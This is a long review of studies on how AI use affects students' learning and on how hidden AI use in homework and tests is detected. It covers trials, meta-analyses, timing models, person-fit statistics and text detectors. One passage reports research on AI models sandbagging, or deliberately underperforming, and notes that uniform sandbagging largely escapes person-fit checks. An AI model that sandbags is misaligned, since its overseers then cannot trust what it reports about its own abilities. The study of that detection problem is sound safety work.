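Chen and colleagues found direct evidence that students differ in how they use AI. Once everyone in the proof course had access, less confident students used the chatbot more. Every 100 extra messages to it went with a score about three points lower on the next exam, after the researchers accounted for earlier marks and confidence. They found no such link for the tool that required a written attempt first. But a student who falls behind halfway through the term may send more messages and also do worse on the exam, and adjusting for earlier marks wouldn't account for that.

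*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. According to Fan's summary, signs of heavy reliance on AI during practice predicted smaller gains in skill for programmers who used it as a substitute for practice, but not for those who used it alongside practice. Here too, the programmers chose how to practise, a problem that larger samples don't solve.

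Trials that randomise the interface avoid that objection. Li, Liu and Ye's results are good evidence that the instructions given to a chatbot can change how much students learn from it, but weaker evidence about why. Students with the guided version also spent about half a minute longer on each problem, so both the extra time and the extra thinking might have helped them. Fan counts three experiments that randomised the kind of help a system gave, and none that randomised how the mental work was actually divided.

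One of the three was the Turkish trial. In another, with 968 participants, people practised writing empathetic messages while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 SD on most measures. That fits the usual explanation. The third fits less well, because students who received specific suggestions on their work had about three times the odds of revising it compared with students who received only prompts to reflect. Leaving more of the thinking to learners doesn't help if they don't know how to do it, although whether students revise their work doesn't show what they can later do alone.

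A few researchers have tried to assign how people use AI more directly. *AI and College Student Learning* (Hao, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 660 students to no use, brief use or engaging use of ChatGPT for a course quiz. The Nottingham trial gave students written advice, which produced no benefit, but they may have ignored it. Feedback from Maier and colleagues reduced requests for complete answers, and test scores seemed to rise a little. This may be the closest to a direct test so far, and it modestly supports the usual explanation.

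Results may depend just as much on whether learners hand over the same work that the test later requires. The Turkish pupils could hand over maths problems and then had to solve almost identical ones. The Middlebury students handed over some of the writing but were tested on the topic. They spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, so AI may have freed time for what the test measured. This is Lodge and Loble's distinction between extraneous and intrinsic load. The distinction doesn't fully explain the results, because students who had had access to AI also wrote better essays a week later. Researchers also have to decide which work is intrinsic before they see the scores, because afterwards they could choose whichever label fits the result.

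### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average effect, and the averages for AI in education look far better than the results of most of the trials above. *The Impact of ChatGPT on Students' Academic Achievement* (Liu, Zuo and Lu, 2025) reports an average gain of 0.58 SD. *Can ChatGPT as a generative AI tool enhance university student academic achievement?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.96 SD, which would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 83rd percentile.

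Some of the difference comes from what the studies measured. Fan describes another average, 0.7 SD, as a gain in performance, and notes that reviews that separate types of outcome find a short-term boost but uncertain transfer.

Small studies can inflate the averages further through publication bias. If researchers split 30 students into two equal groups, chance differences between the groups are so large that a result is statistically significant only if the observed gap is about 0.75 SD or more. If journals publish mainly significant results, nearly all published studies of that size will show large effects, even if the true effect is small. Liu, Zuo and Lu found larger effects in studies with 21 to 40 participants than in studies of other sizes, and Yu and colleagues found larger effects in classes of fewer than 50. This pattern suggests publication bias but doesn't prove it, because small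 classes may also be better places to learn.

Fan cites a meta-analysis of AI in mathematics education in which Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) found a smaller average effect of 0.42 SD (plausible range 0.13 to 0.72) and warned of substantial publication bias. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies by Liang and colleagues (2026), in which only 21% met minimum requirements for statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect.

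The trials in the table have the same problem to varying degrees. A simple comparison needs about 400 learners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 SD. For an effect of 0.27 SD, it needs about 430 learners in total, roughly twice as many as Contractor and Reyes had, although adjusting for students' earlier scores can reduce that number. Estimates from small samples can also be unstable. Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 programmers, found a loss of 1.7 SD, and their main experiment found less than half of that. They had expected the estimate to shrink and had planned the main experiment around a loss of 0.85 SD.

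Low statistical power also makes it hard to tell from a meta-analysis when AI helps and when it doesn't. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) reports no significant differences in AI's effect by subject, task type, study length, test type or model version. These factors may not matter, or the available studies may be too small and varied to show that they do.

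Most of the trials also lasted minutes or a few weeks, while students now use AI for years. Researchers have longer records, including data on more than 25,000 secondary students in China and on users of the learning platform ALEKS, but nobody assigned those students to use AI or go without it.

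## How AI use distorts homework marks and other unsupervised scores

In the trials above, the researchers knew who had been given AI, and they tested everyone without it. A teacher marking homework usually doesn't know who used AI and can't ensure that students work without it.

### A simple model of a homework mark

Suppose a student hands a share *r* of an assignment to an AI and does the rest herself. Her unassisted ability *θ* (theta) is the mark she would get alone, and *q* is the mark the AI's work would get. Her homework mark *H* is then

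*H* = (1 − *r*)*θ* + *rq*

A student with an ability of 80 who does all the work himself (*r* = 0) gets 80. A student with an ability of 50 who hands 80% of the work to an AI that would score 95 gets 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 95 = 86. Her mark is 6 points higher than his, although her ability is 30 points lower. She gets a higher mark than he does whenever she hands more than two thirds of the work to this AI.

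If both students handed over 80%, they would get 92 and 86. The order would be right again, but a 30-point gap in ability would become a 6-point gap in marks. In general, one extra point of ability adds only 1 − *r* points to the mark. Marks also contain some random error, from a generous grader or a lucky guess. An error of 3 marks is small compared with a 30-point gap, but it is half of a 6-point gap.

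A teacher who suspects AI use could try to calculate the student's unaided score with *θ* = (*H* − *rq*)/(1 − *r*). For a mark of 86 and an AI that scores 95, the result is 50 if the student handed over 80% of the work and 65 if the student handed over 70%. The teacher would therefore need to know *r*, the share handed over, precisely, and usually has no way to measure it.

The model also predicts that marks will bunch near *q* as more students use a good AI. Grades at one university seem to have moved in that direction. According to The Decoder, a UC Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades found that the share of As in courses heavy on writing or programming rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's launch. The increase was concentrated in unsupervised homework.

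Strong students may get better work out of an AI because they ask better questions and catch its mistakes. In that case *q* rises with *θ*, and the mark keeps more information about ability than the model implies. Using an AI that is worse than the student lowers her mark. The model also treats *θ* as fixed, although the purpose of homework is to raise it. If offloading slows learning, the same choice that raises *H* also leaves *θ* lower than it would otherwise be.

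### Copying before chatbots

Long before ChatGPT, students could avoid nearly all the work of a problem by copying from a classmate. Palazzo, Lee and colleagues studied this among MIT physics students who submitted homework through an online system (*Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying*, 2010). The system recorded when a student opened a problem and when they submitted the correct answers. The researchers classified a problem as copied if that time was too short for an average student to read the problem and type the answers, according to MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds*.

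In the autumn 2003 course, about half the students copied less than 10% of their problems, and one in ten copied more than 50%. The Tech's *MasteringPhysics copiers are more likely to fail 8.01T* (2010) reports that these heavy copiers scored 1.3 SD lower on the final exam than the students who copied least. The researchers also give a figure of 2 SD, which they got by extrapolating the trend from the heavy copiers, who had copied 62% of their problems on average, to a student who copied everything.

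Measures of students' initial ability in maths and physics had little or no connection with how much they copied, so the copiers hadn't simply been weaker from the start. Copying was associated with a decline on exam problems that required an algebraic answer, like the homework problems the students had copied. It had no significant link with how much they learned about physics concepts, which the researchers measured with tests before and after the course. Lee argued that this strongly implies copying caused the decline, because the copiers did learn the material they hadn't copied.

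That is good evidence that copiers had not stopped learning altogether, but it isn't conclusive. Two nights before a deadline, students who copied little had finished about half the assignment, while those who copied over 30% of their problems had finished about 15%. Students who were short of time may have practised less algebra in every way but still picked up the concepts in class. The share of copied problems later fell from about 11% to under 3%, and fewer students failed. But MIT had also changed how it taught the course, including by giving students more contact with teachers, and those changes alone might have reduced failures.

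Copying was also more common than students admitted. An anonymous survey showed about a third less of it than the researchers detected.

Homework marks continued to lose value as evidence in the following years. Glass and Kang (2020) compared 2,433 college students' answers to homework questions with their answers to exam questions on the same facts or principles. The share of students who did not benefit from answering the homework correctly rose from 14% in 2008 to 55% in 2017. Rutgers, where the study took place, noted that students increasingly used smartphones for homework over the same period. Other things also changed in those nine years, but the rise came before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

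### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) analysed 30 months of data on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The pupils took closed-book exams every month in seven to nine subjects. They also submitted weekly homework on a digital platform that recorded how long they took. The homework data cover only 18,345 pupils and 20 months. In June 2025, the local education bureau asked pupils when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the June 2025 survey.

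Pupils chose whether and when to start using AI, so the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in scores between groups. Suppose pupils who started using AI in October averaged 100 in September and 78 the following April, while pupils who never used it went from 100 to 98. The first group fell by 22 points and the second by 2, so the estimated effect of AI is −20 points. Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a harder exam. Comparing changes rather than scores also removes any constant difference between the groups, such as one having always been better at maths.

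Because pupils started in different months, the researchers made a separate comparison for each starting month and then averaged the results. For pupils who started in month *g*, the effect in a later month *t* is

effect(*g*, *t*) = (their average change from month *g* − 1 to month *t*) − (never-users' average change over the same months)

This is the effect of AI only if the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI, an assumption called parallel trends.

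The first three results in the table are averages for the period six to ten months after pupils first used AI. The last two are for pupils who had started using AI at least two years before the exam.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | −30%, from 64 to 45 minutes |
| Monthly exam score | −20% |
| College entrance exam | −18% |
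| High school entrance exam | −24% |

The score percentages are relative to a baseline mean, which is the average score across all the months before pupils started using AI. If that average were 60 marks out of 100, a 20% fall would be 12 marks, not 20.

Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. The figure is so large partly because the researchers averaged each pupil's scores across subjects, and those averages vary less than scores in a single subject. In maths alone, scores fell by 22% of the baseline, or 0.84 SD. That is still about four times the 0.2 SD loss in the Turkish trial, although the two results are similar as percentages (22% and 17%).

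Losses were largest in social sciences such as politics and geography, averaging 27%, compared with 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Pupils who had started in the top third lost 24%, while those in the bottom third lost 16%.

### When better homework predicts worse exams

Before pupils started using AI, those with higher homework scores tended to do better in exams. After they started, the relationship reversed for those with above-average homework scores, so the higher their score, the worse they did in exams. AI users who scored 20% above the average on homework also spent less time on it, taking 43 minutes per assignment compared with 62 for those with an average score.

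The homework-mark model can produce this pattern if weaker students hand over more of their work to AI. Students with abilities of 80, 65 and 50 who hand over 0%, 60% and 80% would get marks of 80, 83 and 86, the reverse of their true order. In the Chinese data, though, the pupils who rushed their homework had scored similarly to everyone else on earlier exams. It's more likely that offloading raised their homework marks and also left them knowing less.

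Strömberg and colleagues classify AI users as outsourcing their homework if they finish it in under 50 minutes, and as fully outsourcing it if they finish in under 45. They use the word more narrowly than Lodge and Loble, because their definition depends only on time, not on the kind of work the pupil handed over. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% were outsourcing by this definition and 50% were fully outsourcing.

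Most of the exam losses were in this group. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on their homework did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, and got higher homework marks. Making pupils spend longer might not fix the problem, since those who took their time had chosen to, perhaps because their parents were watching or they knew better ways to study with AI.

The time saved on homework also seems too small to explain the 20% fall in pupils' exam scores. It came to two to three hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. The researchers suggest that homework is unusually effective study because it makes pupils retrieve what they know, and that pupils who outsourced it may have outsourced other schoolwork too.

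### Did AI cause the losses?

Before they started using AI, future users scored within about 0.2% of pupils who never used it, and the two groups' scores moved together, so it wasn't simply that weaker pupils turned to AI more. But parallel trends in the past can't rule out something that leads a pupil to use AI and lowers her marks at the same time. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave home to find work. Their child might start using AI because nobody is there to help with homework, and do worse at school because her parents are gone.

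Strömberg and colleagues answer that only five pupils who weren't using AI had scores that fell by more than 20% over six months. If family crises or illness often caused drops that large, the drops should have shown up in 2022 and 2023, when most pupils weren't using AI yet. Demombynes accepts that outside shocks probably played a very minor part.

Scores also fell by about 23% on exams that were the same across the county, so changes teachers might have made to their monthly exams as more of their pupils used AI probably don't explain the losses. The losses were larger for pupils who reported more use, from 5% for those who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who used it for five hours or more. This is consistent with AI use causing the losses, although pupils who were already losing interest in school might also have used AI more.

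The starting dates are harder to trust. Pupils reported them from memory, sometimes almost three years later, although teachers told them to check when they had registered their accounts. The study finds losses of around 25% in early 2023 among pupils who said they had started five months before. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Doubao, one of the most popular tools among these pupils, came out in August 2023. It's unclear which tool could have done their homework so well in September or October 2022. If they started in December, their scores fell faster than those of later users, who had better tools.

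The entrance exam results have the same problem. Pupils who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, before Doubao existed and when pupils in mainland China needed a VPN to reach ChatGPT. The researchers also had only one or two entrance exam scores per pupil, so they couldn't check whether users and non-users had parallel trends. Across all AI users, including recent ones, the estimated loss was about 7% on both exams. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, describes the 24% as a fall in overall student performance, but that figure applies only to the longest-standing users.

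It also seems surprising that pupils without AI generally took at least 50 minutes on their homework, since some could presumably have copied from classmates, as students at MIT did, and finished sooner.

The problem with dates affects the main result for monthly exams less, because that result also includes pupils who started in 2024, when capable chatbots were easy to get. For those who started in January 2025, the loss after five months was 16%. That is probably a better guide to the effect of current tools than the 25% from early 2023, but it's still large compared with the results of most randomised trials. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI even raised unaided scores, although those students used it in supervised sessions rather than for months of homework at home.

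A teacher can judge whether homework marks are still informative without knowing what caused the drop in exam scores. Even if AI use didn't cause it, a high homework mark from an AI user in this county was a sign of weaker exam performance.

### Predicting unassisted scores from assisted ones

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested how well people's scores with AI available predict what they can do without it. They analysed results from 124 American adults with degrees, who solved logic puzzles in three phases. The first and last were short tests without AI, and the middle one lasted 20 minutes. In each puzzle, participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. They got two attempts and then saw the solution, so they could improve with practice.

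In the middle phase, 42 participants had no AI, and the rest could click a button for help. Each click revealed the correct position of one object, chosen at random. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right, so wrong advice couldn't affect the results. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help lost the participant 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. Participants received a small bonus based on their points.

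The researchers measured performance as the number of correctly placed objects per minute. They fitted a single regression line to all participants, predicting each person's final-phase score from their middle-phase score. On average, the line overestimated the final scores of participants who had asked for help by 0.22 objects per minute and underestimated the scores of those who hadn't by 0.15.

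These two errors are a single finding, because the regression's errors average out to zero across everyone, so if it overestimates one group it must underestimate the other. The useful number is the difference between the two errors, 0.37 objects per minute, which is about a tenth of either group's rate in the final phase (3.42 for those who had asked for help and 3.86 for the others). A teacher who uses one rule to predict everyone's exam marks from their homework marks will likewise expect too much from students who use AI and too little from those who don't.

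People chose whether to ask the AI for help, and 33 of the 82 with access never did, so the gap doesn't prove that asking made anyone worse. The randomised groups give weaker evidence in the same direction. From the first phase to the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. The difference between no help and cheap help passed only a lenient significance test (one-sided, at the 10% level).

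### Solo share and the latent ability model

Wu and colleagues also looked at when people asked for help. They defined a participant's solo share as the fraction of their time on a puzzle that passed before they first asked the AI for anything, averaged over the puzzles in the middle phase. Someone who works alone for 90 seconds, asks for help and finishes 30 seconds later has a solo share of 75% on that puzzle. Someone who asks immediately has 0%, and someone who never asks has 100%.

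To relate solo share to learning, the researchers needed a measure of ability that took account of both speed and accuracy, because a person can get faster by being careless. They used a latent ability model, which treats ability as a hidden quantity that shows itself imperfectly in several measurements. If *θ*₁ is a participant's ability in the first phase, the model assumes that

accuracy = average accuracy + *θ*₁ + error

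log response time = average log response time − *θ*₁ + error

A more able person is therefore likely to be both more accurate and faster. The final phase uses the same two equations with ability *θ*₃ = *θ*₁ + *δ*, where *δ* is how much the person's ability changed. The model then relates that change to where the person started and how much they worked alone:

*δ* = *α*₀ + *α*₁*θ*₁ + *α*₂ × solo share + error

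The researchers estimated all of these together, on standardised scales. The average gain *α*₀ was 0.67. People who started with lower ability improved more, so *α*₁ was negative (−0.53). A solo share one standard deviation above average was associated with an extra gain of about 0.125. When they replaced solo share with the number of times a person had asked for help, they found almost no relationship with gain (0.0004).

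A person who asks for help five times after struggling with a puzzle may learn more than one who asks once at the beginning, but the evidence is fragile. The 95% interval for the effect of solo share ran from 0.002 to 0.246, and it included zero once the researchers controlled for each person's group. Of the 124 participants, 75 had a solo share of 100% because they never asked for help, many of them because they had no AI. The result therefore partly compares people who used AI with people who didn't, which makes it weaker evidence about the best moment to ask.

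Solo share also measures time rather than thinking. A participant who stares at a puzzle for a minute before asking for help gets the same credit as one who spends that minute working out where four of the objects go. The studies at MIT and in China relied on timestamps too, so a student who opened an assignment, went to lunch and then pasted in the answers would have appeared to spend a long time working on it.

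## Detecting hidden AI use from patterns in test answers

Like timestamps, students' own accounts of their AI use can be misleading. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. The researchers looked for hidden AI use in their own study by comparing questions that are easy to give to a chatbot with questions that aren't, and supervised tests with unsupervised ones.

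### Word problems and graph problems

The data come from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. The researchers analysed 3.2 million student learning records from 2015 to 2025, covering grade 5 to college algebra.

They called word problems AI-susceptible because a student can paste one into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. They called graph problems AI-resistant because a student has to read a plot and then draw or move something on it inside ALEKS. Times should have fallen on both kinds of problem if students were rushing more than before or the platform had changed, but mainly on word problems if students were using chatbots.

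This is a difference-in-differences design like the one in the Chinese study, except that it compares kinds of question instead of kinds of pupil. The regression is

*Y*(*j*, *q*) = *δ*(*j*) + *τ*(*q*) + *β* × *S*(*j*) × *T*(*q*) + error

*Y* is the average logarithm of the time students spent on topic *j* in quarter *q*. The term *δ*(*j*) accounts for differences in the usual time between topics, and *τ*(*q*) accounts for anything that affected all topics in a given quarter. *S* is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. *T* is 0 until ChatGPT's release and then rises by 1 every quarter. The slope *β* is therefore the change per quarter in time spent on word problems relative to graph problems.

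For college students, *β* was −0.0284 per quarter. Over 11 quarters that adds up to −0.312 in log time, which multiplies the time by exp(−0.312) = 0.73. By the end of the period, they were spending about 27% less time on word problems than they would have if those times had followed the times for graph problems. That figure assumes the gap grew steadily. When the researchers instead assumed a single jump at ChatGPT's release, they estimated a drop of 10%, which is closer to an average over the whole period.

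| Students | Change in time on word problems after 11 quarters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

Times on graph problems stayed about the same. You would expect this age pattern if AI were responsible, since older students do more of their work alone and can use chatbots more freely.

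Before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower on word problems relative to graph problems. If that trend would have continued without ChatGPT, the real drop for college students was closer to 36%. But the earlier changes look partly cyclical, so the trend may not have continued.

### Proctored and unproctored tests

Students might also have become faster at word problems for reasons other than AI use. To check this, the researchers used the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 US colleges use to decide which maths course a new student can take. Some students take it under supervision and others at home.

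Most questions on this test depend on the student's earlier answers, so the students who see a particular question aren't a random sample. To analyse correct answers, the researchers used only the one question in 30 that ALEKS assigns at random. They also included only retakes, which students sit after a chance to practise on the platform. The table shows how word problems changed relative to graph problems over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release.

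| | Proctored | Unproctored |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the question | No change | −12% |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |

The time gap disappeared under supervision, so students hadn't become faster at word problems in general. They also got fewer word problems right when supervised and more right when unsupervised.

Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A student who gets 80% of questions right has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 25% gives 3 to 1, or 75% right, and raising them by 85% gives 7.4 to 1, or 88% right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that scores on supervised tests fell from about 80% to about 60%. That would cut the odds by more than 60%, far more than the model's estimate.

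People scored higher on unsupervised tests even before ChatGPT. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2020 meta-analysis of 49 studies in which people scored 0.20 SD higher without supervision, mostly on tasks whose answers were easy to look up. Some of such a difference could come from the stress of being watched. Stress is less likely to explain the ALEKS data, because it would have had to start affecting word problems more than graph problems just as ChatGPT came out.

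### How much the ALEKS study proves

The evidence that students used AI on unsupervised tests is fairly strong. They were faster and more accurate only on word problems and only when unsupervised, and it's hard to think of anything else that would cause this.

The evidence that they learned less is weaker. The 25% fall comes from only 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the margin of error runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. The *p*-value was 0.037, meaning that a result at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if nothing had changed. The researchers also shuffled the labels "susceptible" and "resistant" among the questions 1,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a fall or rise that large. This happened in 5.6% of shuffles across all the questions and 2.7% of shuffles among questions of similar difficulty.

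Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no explanation based on the curriculum, the platform or the mix of students could produce opposite changes in supervised and unsupervised tests. That is true of any single explanation, but two separate causes could together produce this pattern. If students' reading had worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, their scores on supervised word problems would fall, while cheating would still raise their scores on unsupervised ones. The researchers can't rule this out because they couldn't see who used AI and didn't follow individual students from practice to test. Their explanation does fit the loss that Bastani and colleagues found when they randomly gave pupils access to AI.

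Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. The company sells maths practice, so it has no obvious interest in finding that students are learning less from it. However, outsiders have to request the data to check the analysis.

Graph problems may not stay AI-resistant, which is a bigger problem for anyone repeating the study. AI models can now read images and operate a web browser, so a student could have one complete a graph problem inside ALEKS. If many students did this, times on graph problems would fall as well, and the gap between the two kinds of problem would shrink. An analyst who looked only at the gap would conclude that students were using AI less, even though they were using it more.

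Test designers can check which questions are still resistant by giving them to current models. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues did this in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They ran a 22-question chemistry test, which 931 students had taken, 20 times on each of six chatbots. A question shows differential item functioning when people from two groups who do equally well on the rest of the test have different chances of getting it right. The chatbots had an advantage on a question about conservation of mass (98% correct, compared with 48% for students) and a disadvantage on one about gas volumes (37% compared with 78%) and on some questions with diagrams. But the newer models scored far higher overall than the older ones, so a list of resistant questions can go out of date quickly.

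### Looking for one student's AI use

Even if the ALEKS results are right, they don't show how many students used AI. The regression averages the logarithms of the times, which gives a lot of weight to very short ones. Suppose a word problem normally takes 240 seconds, and copying the answer from a chatbot takes 20. Students would need to copy only about one word problem in eight to produce the whole 27% drop. That could mean all of them copying occasionally or a few copying everything.

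An examiner can look for students who are copying by comparing each student's response times with predicted times. A common model predicts the logarithm of a response time from how long the question usually takes and how fast the student usually works. If a question usually takes 90 seconds and a student usually takes 20% less time than average, the model predicts 72 seconds. A correct answer in 15 seconds would be suspicious, especially on a hard question. But the student may have seen the question before, and a student who knows about the method can wait before entering a copied answer.

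A student may also start using AI partway through a test. Change-point methods estimate when someone's pace shifts, and *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) allows that point to differ from person to person. A shift can also mean that the student was running out of time and started guessing. Checking whether the fast answers were right helps distinguish guessing from AI use.

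Exam software can record other behaviour too. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) counted how often students selected text, right-clicked or moved away from the exam page, because using browser extensions to cheat can involve these actions. Akçapınar (2026), in *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, used similar signals to label 23 of 52 programming students as high-risk. He then predicted the labels from the students' online activity in the first eight weeks of the course, with 73% accuracy. Labelling every student low-risk would have been 56% accurate. Nobody confirmed that the 23 students had used AI, and all 52 took the exam under supervision, so the 73% measures how well the method predicts the risk labels, which may not reflect AI use.

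### Unusual patterns of right and wrong answers

A student who gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong may have had help. Person-fit statistics measure how unusual a set of answers is for someone with that total score. One of the simplest, *G*, counts the pairs of questions in which the student got the easier one wrong and the harder one right.

Take a five-question test, ordered from easiest to hardest, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each of these students got three right:

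| Answers | *G* | *G* as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 1 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0 0 1 1 1 | 6 | 1 |

With *r* right answers out of *J* questions, the maximum is *r*(*J* − *r*), which here is 3 × 2 = 6. The last student missed both of the easiest questions and got the three hardest right.

Chatbots can produce high values because they tend to get different questions wrong than students do. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) compared real students' answers on two tests with those of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which each took the tests 20 times. On *G* and three related statistics, the chatbots' patterns were clearly more unusual than the students'. However, this difference between groups doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag an honest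 student. The method also works best on tests with at least 20 questions, and it works less well as more students cheat, because it compares each student's answers with those of the rest of the class.

The method also fails when the AI is very good. A perfect set of answers has no wrong ones, so *G* is 0, as it is for an excellent student. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) proposes a way around this for multiple-choice questions with images. For each question, the teacher secretly picks one of the wrong options at random and alters the image slightly so that an AI is more likely to choose it. An honest student who gets a four-option question wrong has a one in three chance of picking the planted option, as long as the alteration doesn't mislead people too. If she gets eight wrong, her chance of picking the planted option every time is 1 in 6,561. This approach isn't meant to catch students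 who use AI for just a few questions or who check its answers.

Using AI for every question can also be harder to detect than using it for some. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found something similar when it applied person-fit to AI models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The method caught models that sandbagged on selected questions but largely missed those that sandbagged throughout. Uniform sandbagging did show up as a change in overall ability when compared with the model's genuine performance. For a student, an earlier supervised score could provide that comparison.

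### AI-text detectors

Examiners can check essays with software that estimates whether an AI wrote the text. These detectors can flag text that a person wrote, which is a false positive, or miss text that an AI wrote. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written text it catches.

The best commercial detectors now produce very few false positives on ordinary human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran the detector Pangram on 5,000 research abstracts published before ChatGPT, and it flagged one. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested two detectors on five-essay applications to a US master's programme. For applications from before ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants, and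 Pangram for 0.3%. These rates rose when the researchers also counted essays that the detectors labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing.

Older detectors were much worse, particularly for people writing in a second language. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Isley and colleagues found no sign that international applicants received more false positives than others.

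How much AI text a detector misses depends heavily on which model wrote it. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite human abstracts, and Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, set to flag 1% of human abstracts. One trained on text from Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, probably because the new model's vocabulary was so different. Using 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts.

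By contrast, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent AI models. Text that an AI writes from scratch may be easier to detect than a rewritten abstract. Even with no mistakes in 200 texts, the true error rate could be as high as about 2%.

Detectors also can't identify whose ideas are in a text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts. Neither flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. But when the researchers asked an AI to improve the prose of abstracts, the detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the results, depending on the detector and when the abstract was published. The researchers call these light edits, although the AI was free to change more than grammar. They then ran all the AI versions, including abstracts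 the AI had written from scratch, through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, and the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the results. A student who uses AI to polish her own essay can therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector catches 90% of students who used AI and wrongly flags 2% of those who didn't. That sounds accurate, but how far you should trust a flag also depends on how many students used AI in the first place, which statisticians call the base rate. Here is what happens when a teacher checks 1,000 students:

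| Students who used AI | Of those, flagged | Honest students flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 16 | 92% |
| 20 (2%) | 18 | About 20 | 48% |

The detector is equally good in both cases. When cheating is rare, though, there are so many honest students that even 2% of them outnumber the cheats it catches. In general, if *p* is the share of students who used AI, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false positive rate, then

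share of flags that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When cheating is rare, a low false positive rate matters more than catching every cheat. Pangram caught about 20% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and flagged 0.02% of human abstracts. At those rates, about 95% of its flags would be right even if only 2% of authors had used that model. But the 0.02% figure rests on one false positive in 5,000 abstracts. The true rate could be as high as 0.11%, in which case only about 79% of the flags would be right. The false positive rate for student essays could also be different.

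False positives also accumulate when a school checks every assignment. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of honest assignments and its errors are independent, an honest student who submits ten assignments has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

A teacher usually doesn't know the base rate of AI use. The detector's results can help estimate it, but detection errors distort those results. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in the 2025 admissions cycle. Most of those flags are probably right, because GPTZero produced so few false positives on the older applications. A flag would be more likely to be wrong in a class where hardly anyone used AI.

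### Asking students to explain their work

Because a flag can be wrong, Karr and colleagues recommend that schools also look at drafts and ask students to explain what they wrote. An examiner at Brown, for example, could have asked a student who handed in the convoluted proof whether a shorter one would work and what would happen to the result if one of the assumptions changed.

Questioning is most useful after other evidence has narrowed the list of students. In the class where 2% used AI, the detector flagged 18 students who had used it and about 20 who hadn't. Suppose 70% of the flagged AI users couldn't explain their work, and 10% of the flagged honest students also failed, perhaps because they were nervous. About 13 AI users and 2 honest students would then fail, so the examiner would be right about roughly 87% of the students who failed both checks. The 70% and 10% are guesses, and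 the real rates would depend on the questions and on how long ago the student did the work.

An oral exam doesn't prove who wrote an assignment, because a student may have had AI write a proof and then studied it until she understood it, or may have written it herself and since forgotten it. If the assignment was meant to teach the proof, the examiner may care more about what the student understands now than about who wrote it.

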